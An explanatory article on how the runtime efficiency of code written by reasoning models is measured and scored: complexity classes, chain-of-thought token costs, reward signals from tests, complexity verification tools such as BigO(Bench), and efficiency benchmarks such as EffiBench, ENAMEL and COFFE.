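# Efficiency of code written by reasoning models, and the length of their chains of thought

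## What do time, space and reasoning length mean here?

A large language model generates text in small pieces, and that text can be a working computer program. The strongest models at programming are reasoning models, which developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Generating a program with a reasoning model takes money and time once, most of which can go on the chain of thought. The program then uses time, memory and energy on every run. Researchers use "efficiency" for both stages, which can cause confusion. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the quality of a model's answers divided by the computation used to produce them. People who optimize code call a program efficient if it runs fast or in little memory, however long it took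 to write.

### One problem, two programs

In the two-sum problem, a program receives a list of n whole numbers and a target, and must find two numbers in the list that add up to the target.

The obvious solution uses two nested loops. The program adds the first number to each later number and compares every sum with the target, then does the same with the second number, and so on. A list of n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Apart from the list, the program needs memory only for a couple of counters.

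The other solution uses a hash table, a data structure that stores each item at a position computed from the item itself, so a program can check for an item without searching through all the others. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, describes a program that goes through the list once, subtracting each number from the target and looking up the difference in the table. If the difference is there, the program has found its pair; if not, it stores the current number. With a target of 10 and the list 3, 8, 7, it looks for 7 and stores 3, looks for 2 and stores 8, then looks for 3 and finds it. A list of n numbers takes at most n lookups and n insertions.

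| Length of list | Nested loops: pairs to check | Hash table: lookups and insertions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 2,000,000 |

*UniCode* (2025), a work on evaluating models' code, converts such counts into time at 100 million operations per second. At that rate nobody would notice a difference on the short list, where the nested loops take about 5 milliseconds. On the long list they take about 83 minutes, and the hash table takes a fiftieth of a second. (A lookup is slower than an addition, so the last figure flatters the hash table. Even at ten times the cost it would finish in a fifth of a second.)

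When the list grew a thousandfold, the work of the hash table also grew a thousandfold, but the work of the nested loops grew a millionfold. This pattern of growth is a program's complexity class, which is O(n) for the hash table and O(n²) for the nested loops. *Lecture 1* (Oliveira, 2023), from an algorithms course at the University of Waterloo, defines the notation: an algorithm runs in time O(f(n)) if there is some constant C such that, on inputs of size n, it needs at most C · f(n) elementary operations to produce a correct answer. An elementary operation is a single addition, multiplication, or read or write of memory. The notation ignores fixed multipliers and smaller terms, so n(n − 1)/2 becomes O(n²), and 10n³ + 100n² + n becomes O(n³). It gives only an upper limit, so a linear program is technically also O(n²), but people who call a program O(n²) nearly always mean that no lower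 class fits.

Memory use is classified in the same way. The nested loops use O(1) extra space, a fixed amount whatever the length of the list. The hash table is faster but may end up holding the whole list, so it uses O(n) space. A third program falls between the two in running time. It sorts the list, marks the smallest and largest numbers, and adds them. If the sum is too small, it moves the lower marker up, and if too large, it moves the upper marker down. The markers need at most about n moves, but sorting takes O(n log n) time, slightly more than linear. With a sorting method that rearranges the list in place, the extra space can stay at O(1).

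A complexity target, meaning a class that a program has to meet, must therefore specify whether it limits time, space or both. The hash table program meets a target of O(n) time, but none of the three programs meets a target of both O(n) time and O(1) extra space.

### Worst cases, average cases and constant factors

The nested loops might find the right pair on the first try, but complexity classes normally describe the worst case, which Oliveira defines as the longest running time over all inputs of a given size. For two-sum with nested loops, the worst case is a list with no matching pair. The average case, also called expected time, is the mean running time over inputs of that size or over a program's own random choices.

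A lookup in the hash table takes constant time on average, so the O(n) in the tutorial is an expected time. If many numbers land on the same position, each lookup there becomes a search through all of them, and in the worst case the whole program takes O(n²) time. This seldom happens with ordinary data, but someone who knows how the table computes its positions may be able to build a list that causes it.

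Complexity classes also leave out constant factors. The nested-loop program in *Two sum (three solutions)*, a teaching page, runs its inner loop over the entire list every time, so it checks each pair twice. Starting the inner loop just after the current number halves the work, but the program is still O(n²). The programming language is another constant factor. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) describes an online judge (a site that automatically tests submitted programs) that allows four seconds for one problem in Python 3 and one second in C++.

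On small inputs, the constants can determine which program is faster. If one hash-table operation takes as long as 20 pair checks, the nested loops are faster on any list of up to about 80 numbers. In Oliveira's more extreme example, an algorithm that takes 100n³ steps is far better in practice than one that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · n, although the second has the lower class. Timing a program on one input doesn't separate the effect of its class from that of its constant, so *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) infers the class from measurements over many input sizes.

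### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. The number of tokens in a text depends on the model's vocabulary. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) added tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%. Token counts from different models are therefore only roughly comparable.

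Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the chain of thought. Qu and colleagues point out that the wait for an answer grows in proportion to reasoning length, because a model produces its tokens one after another. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, reasoning usually takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The company does not show customers the chain of thought, but it reports the number of tokens and bills them as output. In an example from *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a page on the company's community forum, a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens for a 300-token answer, and the customer is billed for about 3,300 tokens.

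Customers have some control over the length of reasoning. OpenAI offers a reasoning effort setting with up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", although a given model may not support them all. The setting influences the amount of reasoning but doesn't fix it, and at any given level the models still use fewer tokens on easier tasks. A customer can also cap the total number of tokens, but if the model reaches the cap in the middle of the chain of thought, the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no program. Developers can influence reasoning length during training, for instance with a length penalty that lowers the reward for longer answers.

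None of these controls directly changes the speed of the finished program. The length of a program's code doesn't indicate its speed either, because the nested loops and the hash table each fit in a few lines.

### When extra thinking pays for itself

The two costs can at least be compared if both have a price. As an illustration, suppose a model uses 5,000 extra tokens to find a faster algorithm, and output tokens cost $25 per million. The extra thinking costs $0.125. If the faster program saves one second of processor time per run, and a processor costs $0.04 an hour, each run saves about $0.000011. The savings cover the cost of the extra thinking after 11,250 runs.

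The break-even number of runs is the price of the extra tokens divided by the value of the processor time that each run saves. If each run saves a millisecond instead of a second, that number rises to 11.25 million. For two-sum, it depends heavily on the size of the input. On a list of a million numbers, the hash table saves about 5,000 seconds per run, so 5,000 tokens spent on finding it would pay for themselves by the third run. On a list of a thousand numbers, breaking even would take more than two million runs.

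This arithmetic leaves out memory and the time people spend waiting for the model or the program. It also assumes that the extra tokens lead to a faster program, which needs to be tested experimentally.

### Passing tests

Most research on code models counts a program as correct if it gives the right output on a set of tests. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of them. Running k samples once per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

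pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no passing program. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the case where 50 of 200 samples pass. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and pass@10 comes to about 0.95. (The guide prints 0.94, which is what the tempting shortcut 1 − 0.75¹⁰ gives. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.) A high pass@10 does not mean that a user will get a working program, since somebody still has to pick the right one out of the ten.

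Developers use the same kind of test in training. In reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, a model attempts a problem, an automatic check gives the attempt a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token of the answer receives that score.

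*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model this way with 16 answers per question. If 4 of 16 programs pass their tests and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program therefore scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the passing answers, including their chains of thought, more likely and those in the failing answers less likely.

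Suppose that two of the four passing programs use nested loops and two use a hash table, which is faster. All four score +1.73, so a model that learns only from passing tests doesn't learn to prefer the faster pair. *RePO* (2025) notes that equal rewards give every answer a score of zero, so if all 16 programs pass, there is no training signal.

Time limits can change this, because programming contests count a program as wrong if it gives correct output too slowly. CSES, a practice site described in *Investigating the Energy Consumption of C++ and Java Solutions* (2024), usually allows one second and 512 MB of memory per test. If the two nested-loop programs in the example fail such a limit, their score drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and the score of the hash-table programs rises to +2.65.

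The limit has this effect only if the test inputs are large enough. At 100 million operations per second, nested loops can process a list of about 14,000 numbers within one second, so they would pass a test suite with shorter lists. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) calls programs that pass in this way "slow positives". *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes one, written for the problem of summing the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. The answer is half the difference between the square of the numbers' sum and the sum of their squares, which can be computed in O(n) time. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a program that multiplies every pair, which takes O(n²) time. The program passed the tests in TACO, an existing collection of problems, because the lists there were short, but it failed on longer ones.

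Some developers do use large test inputs in training. For more than 7,000 contest problems without public tests, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, and asked it for inputs large enough to make incorrect programs run out of time. Even then, a program earns no extra reward for being faster than the time limit requires. With a five-second limit, a program that finishes in 4.9 seconds earns the same reward as one that finishes in 0.1.

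Rewarding measured speed directly would remove that threshold, but short tests also make speed hard to measure reliably. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original tests for its training problems ran for 0.088 seconds on average. With tests this short, timing errors of a few hundredths of a second can make the slower of two correct programs look faster.

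## How can one test whether a program meets a complexity target?

A complexity target applies to inputs of every size, so no finite number of test runs can prove that a program meets it. Reading the source code sometimes gives a proof, but no procedure can give one for every program. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) proves this from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no procedure can solve for all programs.

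No procedure can decide for every program whether it runs in O(n) time. If one existed, it could be used to find out whether any program H ever stops. Consider a new program, P, that takes an input of length n and runs H for n steps. If H is still going, P stops. If H has finished, P runs for another n² steps and then stops. When H never finishes, P runs in linear time on every input. But if H finishes after a million steps, P takes quadratic time on every input longer than a million. Deciding whether P runs in linear time would therefore also decide whether H stops, which no procedure can do in general.

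In Gajser's own construction, P enters an endless loop instead of wasting n² steps. The n² version shows that knowing in advance that a program always stops wouldn't help. The paper also rules out procedures for constant, polynomial and exponential time. However, Gajser found that a procedure can check whether a single-tape Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, meets a bound such as 3n + 2 steps. Machines that fast can only recognize simple patterns, such as whether a text contains an even number of ones.

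Any test that stops at inputs of length one million would also misclassify P. People rarely write programs like P, and several methods work on much ordinary code. Each method still leaves some programs unclassified or gets some wrong.

### Reading the source code

Static analysis works out a program's properties from its source code, without running it. *SPEED* (Gulwani, Mehra and Chilimbi, 2009) describes a Microsoft tool that derives an upper limit on the number of times a program's loops repeat, as a formula in the program's inputs. SPEED adds counters to the code, and each counter goes up by one when a particular loop repeats. An existing tool then looks for an upper limit on each counter. That tool can find only linear limits, so SPEED uses several counters, resets some of them when others advance, and combines the results.

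For the nested loops in two-sum, this approach would use one counter for the outer loop and another for the inner loop. The inner counter resets to zero whenever the outer loop advances. Neither counter can exceed n, so the total number of iterations is at most n + n × n, which is O(n²).

For some loops, SPEED uses a separate counter for each branch. Gulwani and colleagues give the example of a loop that raises y by one until it reaches m, and then raises x by one until it reaches n. SPEED limits the number of repeats to (m − y) + (n − x), using the starting values of x and y and replacing any negative difference with zero. Without that replacement, the limit would be too small whenever y starts above m. In another of their examples, SPEED finds a limit of n + m, while the reasoning that earlier tools used to prove that a loop ends would give (n + 1) × (m + 1), which would put a linear program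 in a quadratic class.

For programs that use data structures, SPEED requires the user to define measures, such as the length of a list, and specify how each operation changes them. Even then, it often fails to find a precise bound. Chambon and colleagues note that its developers reported finding one for "more than half" of the loops they had seen in practice.

Python adds difficulties because the same line of code can belong to different complexity classes. Checking whether a number is in a collection takes constant time on average if the collection is a set, but linear time if it is a list. Chambon and colleagues also describe a loop that builds a string one character at a time. The loop runs in linear time because the standard Python interpreter extends the string in place, even though each step appears to copy everything so far, which would make the loop quadratic. If a second variable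 still refers to the old string, the interpreter does have to copy it, and the loop becomes quadratic.

### Time limits on large inputs

Programming contests enforce complexity targets indirectly, through time limits. Chambon and colleagues take a problem with lists of up to 300,000 numbers and a limit of one second, which in effect requires an O(n log n) program. At 100 million operations per second, a program that takes n² operations would need 15 minutes, and one that takes n log n would need about 0.05 seconds. The limit easily separates the two, even if their constant factors differ a lot.

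A time limit can't separate O(n log n) from O(n), because a linear program would finish in 0.003 seconds and both would pass. Quadratic programs can also pass if the inputs are too short, like the "slow positives" in AlphaCode's tests, or if the limit is too generous. If the maximum input size is published, a program can also pass by working out the answers for a limited set of inputs in advance instead of using an algorithm of the required class. For these reasons, Chambon and colleagues discard the contests' time and size limits and measure how running time grows with input size.

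### Fitting a curve to measured runs

In *Empirical Computational Complexity* (2007), Goldsmith, Aiken and Wilkerson ran programs on inputs whose sizes spanned several orders of magnitude. Their tool, the Trend Profiler, counts how many times each block of code runs and fits a straight line or a power of the input size to the counts. Counting avoids timing noise but leaves out how long each block takes. Other tools fit curves to running times instead.

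Suppose a program takes 10, 22, 48 and 104 milliseconds on lists of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 numbers. Each time the list doubles, the running time grows by a factor of about 2.2. A linear-time program would take 2 times as long, and a quadratic-time program 4 times as long. For an n log n program, the expected factors are 2.20, 2.18 and 2.17, which match the measurements.

For each class, least squares finds the multiplier that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the measurements. The class with the smallest remaining error is the best fit.

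| Length of list | Measured (ms) | Best O(n) curve | Best O(n log n) curve | Best O(n²) curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 22 | 25.4 | 22.0 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 48 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 27.5 |
| 8,000 | 104 | 101.5 | 104.0 | 110.2 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 32 | under 0.001 | 754 |

A straight line that doesn't have to start at zero would fit much better than the linear curve in the table, with an error of about 4. But that line starts at −4.6 milliseconds, and no program takes negative time on an empty list. Non-negative least squares excludes such curves by requiring every multiplier to be zero or more. The result also depends on which curves the tool tries. A tool that fits only powers of n will report about n^1.13 for this program, which matches the four measurements almost as well as n log n.

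Real measurements are also noisier than those in the example. Suppose that timing errors of up to 10% change the four measurements to 11, 23, 46 and 94 milliseconds. The linear curve then has an error of 1.4 and the n log n curve an error of 17, so the procedure picks the wrong class.

Longer lists fix this. On a list of a million numbers, the original program would take 20 seconds, but a linear program that also took 10 milliseconds on the shortest list would take 10 seconds. The table below gives the possible ratios between the longest and shortest running times if each measurement can be off by 10% in either direction.

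| Longest list (shortest is 1,000) | Ratio if linear | Ratio if n log n |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.5 to 9.8 | 8.5 to 12.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 820 to 1,220 | 1,640 to 2,440 |

The ranges overlap for the shorter list, so a ratio of 9 could come from either class. They stop overlapping when the list has about 30,000 numbers. Quadratic growth is much easier to recognize, and even the four noisy measurements rule it out.

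### The BigO(Bench) framework

Chambon and colleagues automated curve fitting for Python programs because they needed complexity labels for 1.19 million human solutions to contest problems, too many to analyze by hand. They also use the resulting framework to check whether model-written programs meet a complexity target.

The framework starts with a program and one example of its input. Contest programs read their input as a block of text. For two-sum, the first line might be "3 10", giving the length of the list and the target, and the second line "3 8 7", giving the list itself. A language model writes a short parser for each problem that turns this text into typed variables (here two whole numbers and a list). To check a parser, Chambon and colleagues convert the variables back into text and compare it with the original. With several attempts per problem, they got correct parsers for 82%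 of the problems. The choice of parser also limits which complexity labels the framework can return. If the parser splits a graph into its n points and m connections, the label can be O(n + m), but if it keeps the whole graph as one variable, the label can only have one variable.

Next, the framework enlarges the variables, up to 3,072 times their original size. It enlarges them both separately and together, because some depend on one another. In two-sum, the target can grow alone, but the stated length has to match the list. The framework also uses several methods to generate larger values, since one method might produce only easy inputs. For example, if the list grew only by repeating 3, 8 and 7, the nested loops would find 3 and 7 almost immediately, however long the list became.

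The framework runs the program on each input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. It measures the running time and peak memory ten times each. For running time it normally keeps the shortest of the ten, because other activity on the computer slows a program down but doesn't speed it up. In the developers' tests, this improved the framework's accuracy by 3.5% over using the median and by 19% over using the longest time. The framework also sets the first point on each curve to zero, because that point includes Python's warm-up time. Without this correction, it would reproduce only 60% of its own time labels.

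The framework then fits each complexity class in its library by non-negative least squares and picks the class with the smallest error, after adding a penalty for more complicated classes. Without the penalty, a more complicated formula could be chosen just because it fits the noise. The framework also drops terms that contribute almost nothing, so n² plus a tiny multiple of n becomes O(n²). If a program's true class isn't in the library, the framework assigns it the nearest class that is.

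Finally, the framework combines the results from every way of enlarging the input. If the running time grows with both n and m, enlarging them together shows whether the effects add, giving O(n + m), or multiply, giving O(n × m). The overall label is meant to describe the worst case, but the framework can only find the worst case among the inputs it generates. Random inputs almost never trigger the quadratic worst case of the hash-table solution to two-sum, so the framework would probably label that program O(n).

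Measuring so many runs took the paper's experiments about 180,000 hours of processor time. Chambon and colleagues tested two ways to reduce this on 640 programs. Measuring each input once instead of ten times used a tenth of the processor time and still gave 96.6% of the programs the same time label. Keeping ten repeats but limiting inputs to 32 times their original size saved about as much time, but only 44.4% of the labels stayed the same. As in the worked example, a wide range of sizes matters more than precise measurements at each size.

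### How often the labels are right

In the latest version of the paper, the framework's labels agree with human labels on 84% of programs for time (95% confidence interval about 78% to 90%) and 82% for space (about 75% to 89%), based on 125 programs for each. The project page, Meta's *Can LLMs Generate Code with Controlled Time and Space Complexity?*, gives 92% and 84%. These figures come from the first version of the paper, which used only 50 programs for each. With so few programs, 92% is compatible with a true rate between about 81% and 97%, so the drop to 84% for time doesn't mean the framework got worse.

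These rates may be optimistic for other code, because the 125 programs came from test sets from which Chambon and colleagues had already removed programs with unstable labels. Before that filtering, the framework's self-consistency, or how often it gives the same answer when rerun on the same program, was 91.9% for time and 89.1% for space, across more than 10,000 programs for each. For 4.5% of problems, the framework fails to label more than nine in ten solutions.

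An 84% agreement rate means that roughly one label in six is wrong for anyone checking a single program. Comparisons between models can tolerate more error because the same framework labels every model's programs. If it mislabels a certain kind of program, all the models gain or lose points there, and much of the error cancels out.

Chambon and colleagues ran the framework three times on the same 12,800 programs from one model, Gemma 3 27B, to check its consistency. Any two runs gave a program the same complexity class about 97% of the time. Many of the disagreements were between O(n) and O(n log n), as expected from the worked example. The share of programs that passed their tests and met the complexity target was 15.2%, 15.1% and 15.2% in the three runs.

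They then introduced errors by changing labels at random, always to a faster class, or always to a slower one. When models had to write programs that met a complexity target, changing about 3% of the framework's verdicts lowered all the scores by nearly the same proportion and reversed the order of at most 2 of the 66 pairs of models. When they aimed for an error rate of 15%, at most 3 pairs were reversed. The sample of problems contributed about 17 times as much variation to the scores as the 3% error rate did.

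The exception came from a task in which models named the space complexity of existing programs. When Chambon and colleagues changed up to 15% of the correct labels to a lower complexity class, 9 of the 66 pairs of models switched order. One model, Llama 4 Scout, gained 5% while the others lost up to 6.7%. It often answered O(1) when the label was O(n), so changing labels from O(n) to O(1) turned many of its mistakes into correct answers.

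These experiments support the rankings more than the scores. They also don't cover every kind of error. In the program-writing task, the artificial errors affected every model's code at the same rate. If one model often used a construct that the framework handles incorrectly, and the others avoided it, the errors would not cancel out when the models are compared.

### Asking a model to classify the program

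A language model can also read a program and name its complexity class, which takes much less compute than thousands of test runs. In the prompt shown in Meta's *BigO(Bench) Sample Explorer*, Chambon and colleagues asked for the worst case and told the model to assume that inputs can be as large as possible. In early experiments without that instruction, some models classified programs as constant-time because the contest limited the input size.

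The best model that Chambon and colleagues tested, a version of Llama 70B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, gave the right time complexity in 64.2% of cases, compared with 39.5% for always answering O(n). For space complexity, the best model scored 47.7%, hardly better than the 45.4% for always answering O(n). The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. The labels also limit the achievable score, since a model that always agreed with the human experts would match only about 84% of the framework's time labels.

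More detailed instructions, which asked for a ten-step analysis, had mixed effects. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, classified all the sample solutions correctly for 36.1% of problems, up from 33.7%. The reasoning model QwQ 32B fell from 40.3% to 31.8%, which Chambon and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

At these accuracy rates, a model's answer can't replace measurement, but it can be a useful second opinion, especially on programs whose worst case is hard to trigger by running them.

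### Measuring memory

Space complexity is harder to test than time complexity, partly because people disagree about what to count. Every two-sum program has to hold the list, so its total memory is at least O(n). The nested loops and the hash table differ in space complexity only if the input isn't counted.

Chambon and colleagues measure space as extra memory. Reading the input is free, but anything the program builds from it counts, and so does printed output. A program that prints n numbers one at a time therefore uses O(n) space, although it would use O(1) under the convention in many textbooks, which excludes output. The prompt is less clear about whether turning a line of text into a list of numbers, as two-sum programs in Python usually do, counts as an operation on the input. If it does, even the nested loops use O(n) space. Chambon and colleagues attribute the poor results on space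 partly to reasoning models misunderstanding extra memory, but some of the confusion may come from the definition.

The programming language also affects the measurements. In standard Python, a small whole number takes 28 bytes and its place in a list another 8, so a list of a million different numbers takes about 36 MB. The same list takes 4 MB in C with four-byte numbers. The Python interpreter uses several megabytes before the program starts, which can hide the growth on small inputs. Python's hash tables reserve spare room and get much larger when they fill up, so their memory use grows in steps, and a table that grows linearly can appear constant over a narrow range of sizes.

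Tools that measure memory differ in what they count. The operating system can report a program's peak memory, which includes the interpreter, the libraries and the input. The BigO(Bench) framework uses tracemalloc, a Python tool that tracks the memory Python allocates. This leaves out most of the interpreter's fixed overhead, but it can miss memory that libraries written in C request directly from the operating system. A program that allocates most of its memory through such a library might appear to use constant space under tracemalloc and linear space according to the operating system. A space target therefore needs to specify the complexity class, the measuring tool, and whether the input and output count.

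## How is the running cost of correct code scored, and when is the score reliable?

Two programs in the same complexity class can differ several times over in speed, so evaluators also score running cost, which is the time, memory, instructions or energy a program uses on given inputs. Raw times are hard to compare because they also depend on the problem and the computer. Most scores therefore compare a program with one or more reference solutions run on the same computer with the same inputs.

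### Time relative to a reference solution

The simplest score divides a program's running time by that of the reference solution. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EFFIBENCH*, collected 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. Their reference for each problem is a top-rated solution from the site's discussion forum. A model's score is the average ratio over the N problems it solved:

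normalized execution time = (1/N) × Σ (program's time / reference solution's time)

A score of 3 means that the model's programs take three times as long as the references on average. A few very slow programs can raise this average a lot. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 490 of the problems and scored 3.40. Its slowest program took 68.7 times as long as the reference and added about 0.14 to the score. A geometric mean (multiply the N ratios and take the Nth root) is less sensitive to outliers. It also treats a program that is twice as fast and one that is twice as slow as balancing out, since the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, while their ordinary average is 1.25.

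The score leaves out incorrect programs, so it can favor weaker models. Suppose model A solves 50 easy problems with a ratio of 1 and 50 hard problems with a ratio of 3. Model B solves only the easy problems, with a ratio of 1.5. A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, so B appears more efficient, although A's program was faster on every problem that both solved. Huang and colleagues noticed this pattern in their own results, where open models with a lower pass@1 tended to have better efficiency scores.

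### Position among known solutions

Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, compare each program with a range of human solutions, on average 18 for each of 256 LeetCode problems. Their score, Beyond, is

(slowest known time − program's time) / (slowest known time − fastest known time)

A program scores 1 if it beats the fastest known solution, and 0 if it is incorrect or slower than the slowest. Model developers still report this score, for example in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026).

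Beyond measures where a program's running time falls between those of the fastest and slowest known solutions, although Du and colleagues describe it as a percentile, which would be a rank. Suppose the known solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,100 milliseconds. A program that takes 200 milliseconds scores 0.9, even though it is slower than four of the five. A single very slow solution gives nearly all other programs a high score.

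EvalPerf, another benchmark, does use ranks. Its score is the percentage of reference solutions that a program outruns (*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, 2025), which would be 20% in this example. The drawback is that ranks don't measure how much faster one program is than another. A program that took 131 milliseconds or 1,099 milliseconds would also score 20%.

### Runs cut off by a time limit

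Evaluators have to stop programs that run for too long, so they don't know how long those programs would have taken. If they record the time limit as the running time, slow programs look faster than they are. With a limit of 1 second and a reference time of 0.5 seconds, a program that needs 4 seconds gets a ratio of running time to reference time of 2 instead of 8. A program stuck in an endless loop would also get 2.

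Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?*, solve this with a score that falls to zero at the time limit. Their benchmark, ENAMEL, has 142 problems from HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises. Each problem has three levels of tests with increasingly large inputs. The score at level l is

f(l) = max(T − t(l), 0) / (T − t*(l))

Here t(l) is the program's time on its slowest test at that level, and t*(l) is the same for the reference solution. The time limit, T, is twice the reference solution's slowest time at any level. A program that reaches the limit gets zero for that level and all later ones. The program's overall score is the average of its scores at the three levels, with weights of 3, 3 and 4. An incorrect program scores zero.

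In an invented example, a reference solution runs in linear time and a generated program runs in quadratic time. The reference takes at most 0.5 seconds, so T is 1 second.

| Level | Weight | Reference (s) | Program (s) | Score at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.84 / 0.90 = 0.933 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.450 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | stopped at 1.00 | 0 |

The program's overall score is (3 × 0.933 + 3 × 0.450 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.415. The program would have needed 4 seconds at level 3, but its score would be the same if it had needed 4 hours.

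A model's score on a problem, eff@k, is the expected score of the best of k sampled programs. It extends pass@k from pass-or-fail results to graded scores. With n samples in order from the lowest score, e(1), to the highest, e(n), the estimate is

eff@k = Σ (r − 1 choose k − 1) / (n choose k) × e(r), for r from k to n

For k = 1, the formula gives the average score. Suppose the model writes four programs: one as fast as the reference, two that score 0.415 like the program in the table, and one that is incorrect. Then eff@1 is (1 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 0) / 4 = 0.46, while pass@1 is 0.75. The formula gives 0.71 for eff@2.

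The score also depends on the reference solution. For ENAMEL, Qiu and colleagues had an expert write new reference solutions. The expert's program for the nth Fibonacci number, for example, takes a number of steps proportional to log n, while the usual solution takes about n. HumanEval's own reference solutions score only 0.455 on ENAMEL, where matching the expert scores 1, partly because the new tests showed that 11 of them were wrong and 34 exceeded the time limit. *LLM4EFFI* (2025) points out that a program that beats the expert can score above 1.

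### Counting instructions

Running times vary even when the program stays the same. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of PIE, an earlier benchmark, once measured an average speedup of 1.12 times between identical programs. In *COFFE*, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran the same programs repeatedly on the same inputs. The standard deviation of the running time was 2.4% to 5.7% of the mean, compared with 0.003% to 0.005% for the number of instructions the processor executed. The two measures were closely related, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. EvalPerf also uses instruction counts, according to *PerfArena*.

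COFFE's score, efficient@k, uses the formula for pass@k but counts a program only if it is correct and needs fewer instructions than the best reference solution. A program that needs 1% more instructions than that reference is therefore not counted, and neither is one that needs a hundred times as many. In the example with four programs, efficient@1 would be 0 because the fastest only ties with the reference.

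Running time is the number of instructions, multiplied by the average number of clock cycles per instruction and the length of a cycle. Peng and colleagues argue that only the instruction count depends on the program, but the average number of cycles does too. An instruction that needs data from main memory takes many times as long as one whose data is already in the processor's cache. Splitting the work among several processor cores can also shorten the running time without reducing the number of instructions. Instruction counts are therefore a good substitute for time in simple Python programs like those in COFFE, but less so in heavily optimized code.

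### Time and memory together

A program can often save time by using more memory, as the hash table does in two-sum. Huang and colleagues combine time and memory into one score by adding up memory use over the whole run. A program that holds 100 MB for 2 seconds scores 200 MB-seconds, as does one that holds 200 MB for 1 second. Halving the time therefore makes up for doubling the memory, which may not suit a phone with little memory.

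*BEST*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, splits 440 programming tasks into subtasks, each with its own difficulty level and resource limits to reflect different needs. Experts wrote reference solutions with different trade-offs between speed and memory, and the benchmark's score, dual@k, covers both.

### Pairwise wins

Rua and colleagues found no set of human solutions that suited all their problems and languages, so PerfArena compares models directly with each other. Whenever two models solve the same problem in the same language, their programs compete on time, memory and energy, and the lower value wins. A Bradley-Terry model turns these wins into a ranking. It gives each model a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is

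s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and its opponent has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed wins most likely.

A problem that one of the two models fails doesn't count for or against either, so a model can't improve its speed ranking by solving only easy problems. However, running 5% faster counts as much as running 100 times faster, so Rua and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the running-time ratios.

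### When the tests hide the difference

An efficiency score is useful only if more efficient programs run faster on the benchmark's tests. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, checked this for EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury. For each of 1,538 tasks, they ran a baseline solution and a supposedly faster one 30 times each on the benchmark's tests. The second solution was significantly faster in only 94 tasks (6.11%).

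They then compared the code by hand in 308 of the other 1,444 tasks. In 99 of these, the second solution contained no meaningful improvement. Fifteen pairs were identical, 80 differed only in details such as variable names or the order of conditions, and 4 replaced a loop with an equivalent built-in function. (Built-in functions are often faster in Python, so those four are debatable.)

In the remaining 209 tasks, the second solution had a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests didn't expose the difference. One task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The baseline checks every triple in O(n³) time, while the second solution uses a hash table and takes O(n²) time. The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which make 20 triples and 15 pairs. A list of 1,000 numbers would make 166 million triples and about 500,000 pairs.

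Le and colleagues next had language models write more demanding tests, then diagnose and repair any that failed. They used these tests on 1,345 tasks, leaving out the 99 without a meaningful change. The second solution was now significantly faster in 24.0% of tasks with tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25.4% with tests by GPT-4o. Among the 209 tasks with a confirmed improvement, it was significantly faster in 45% and 49%, respectively. COFFE's test generator exposed a difference in at most 2% of the 1,345 tasks.

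| Benchmark | Second solution faster, original tests | Second solution faster, GPT-4o's tests |
|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 56 of 1,000 (6%) | 178 of 882 (20%) |
| ENAMEL | 11 of 164 (7%) | 82 of 138 (59%) |
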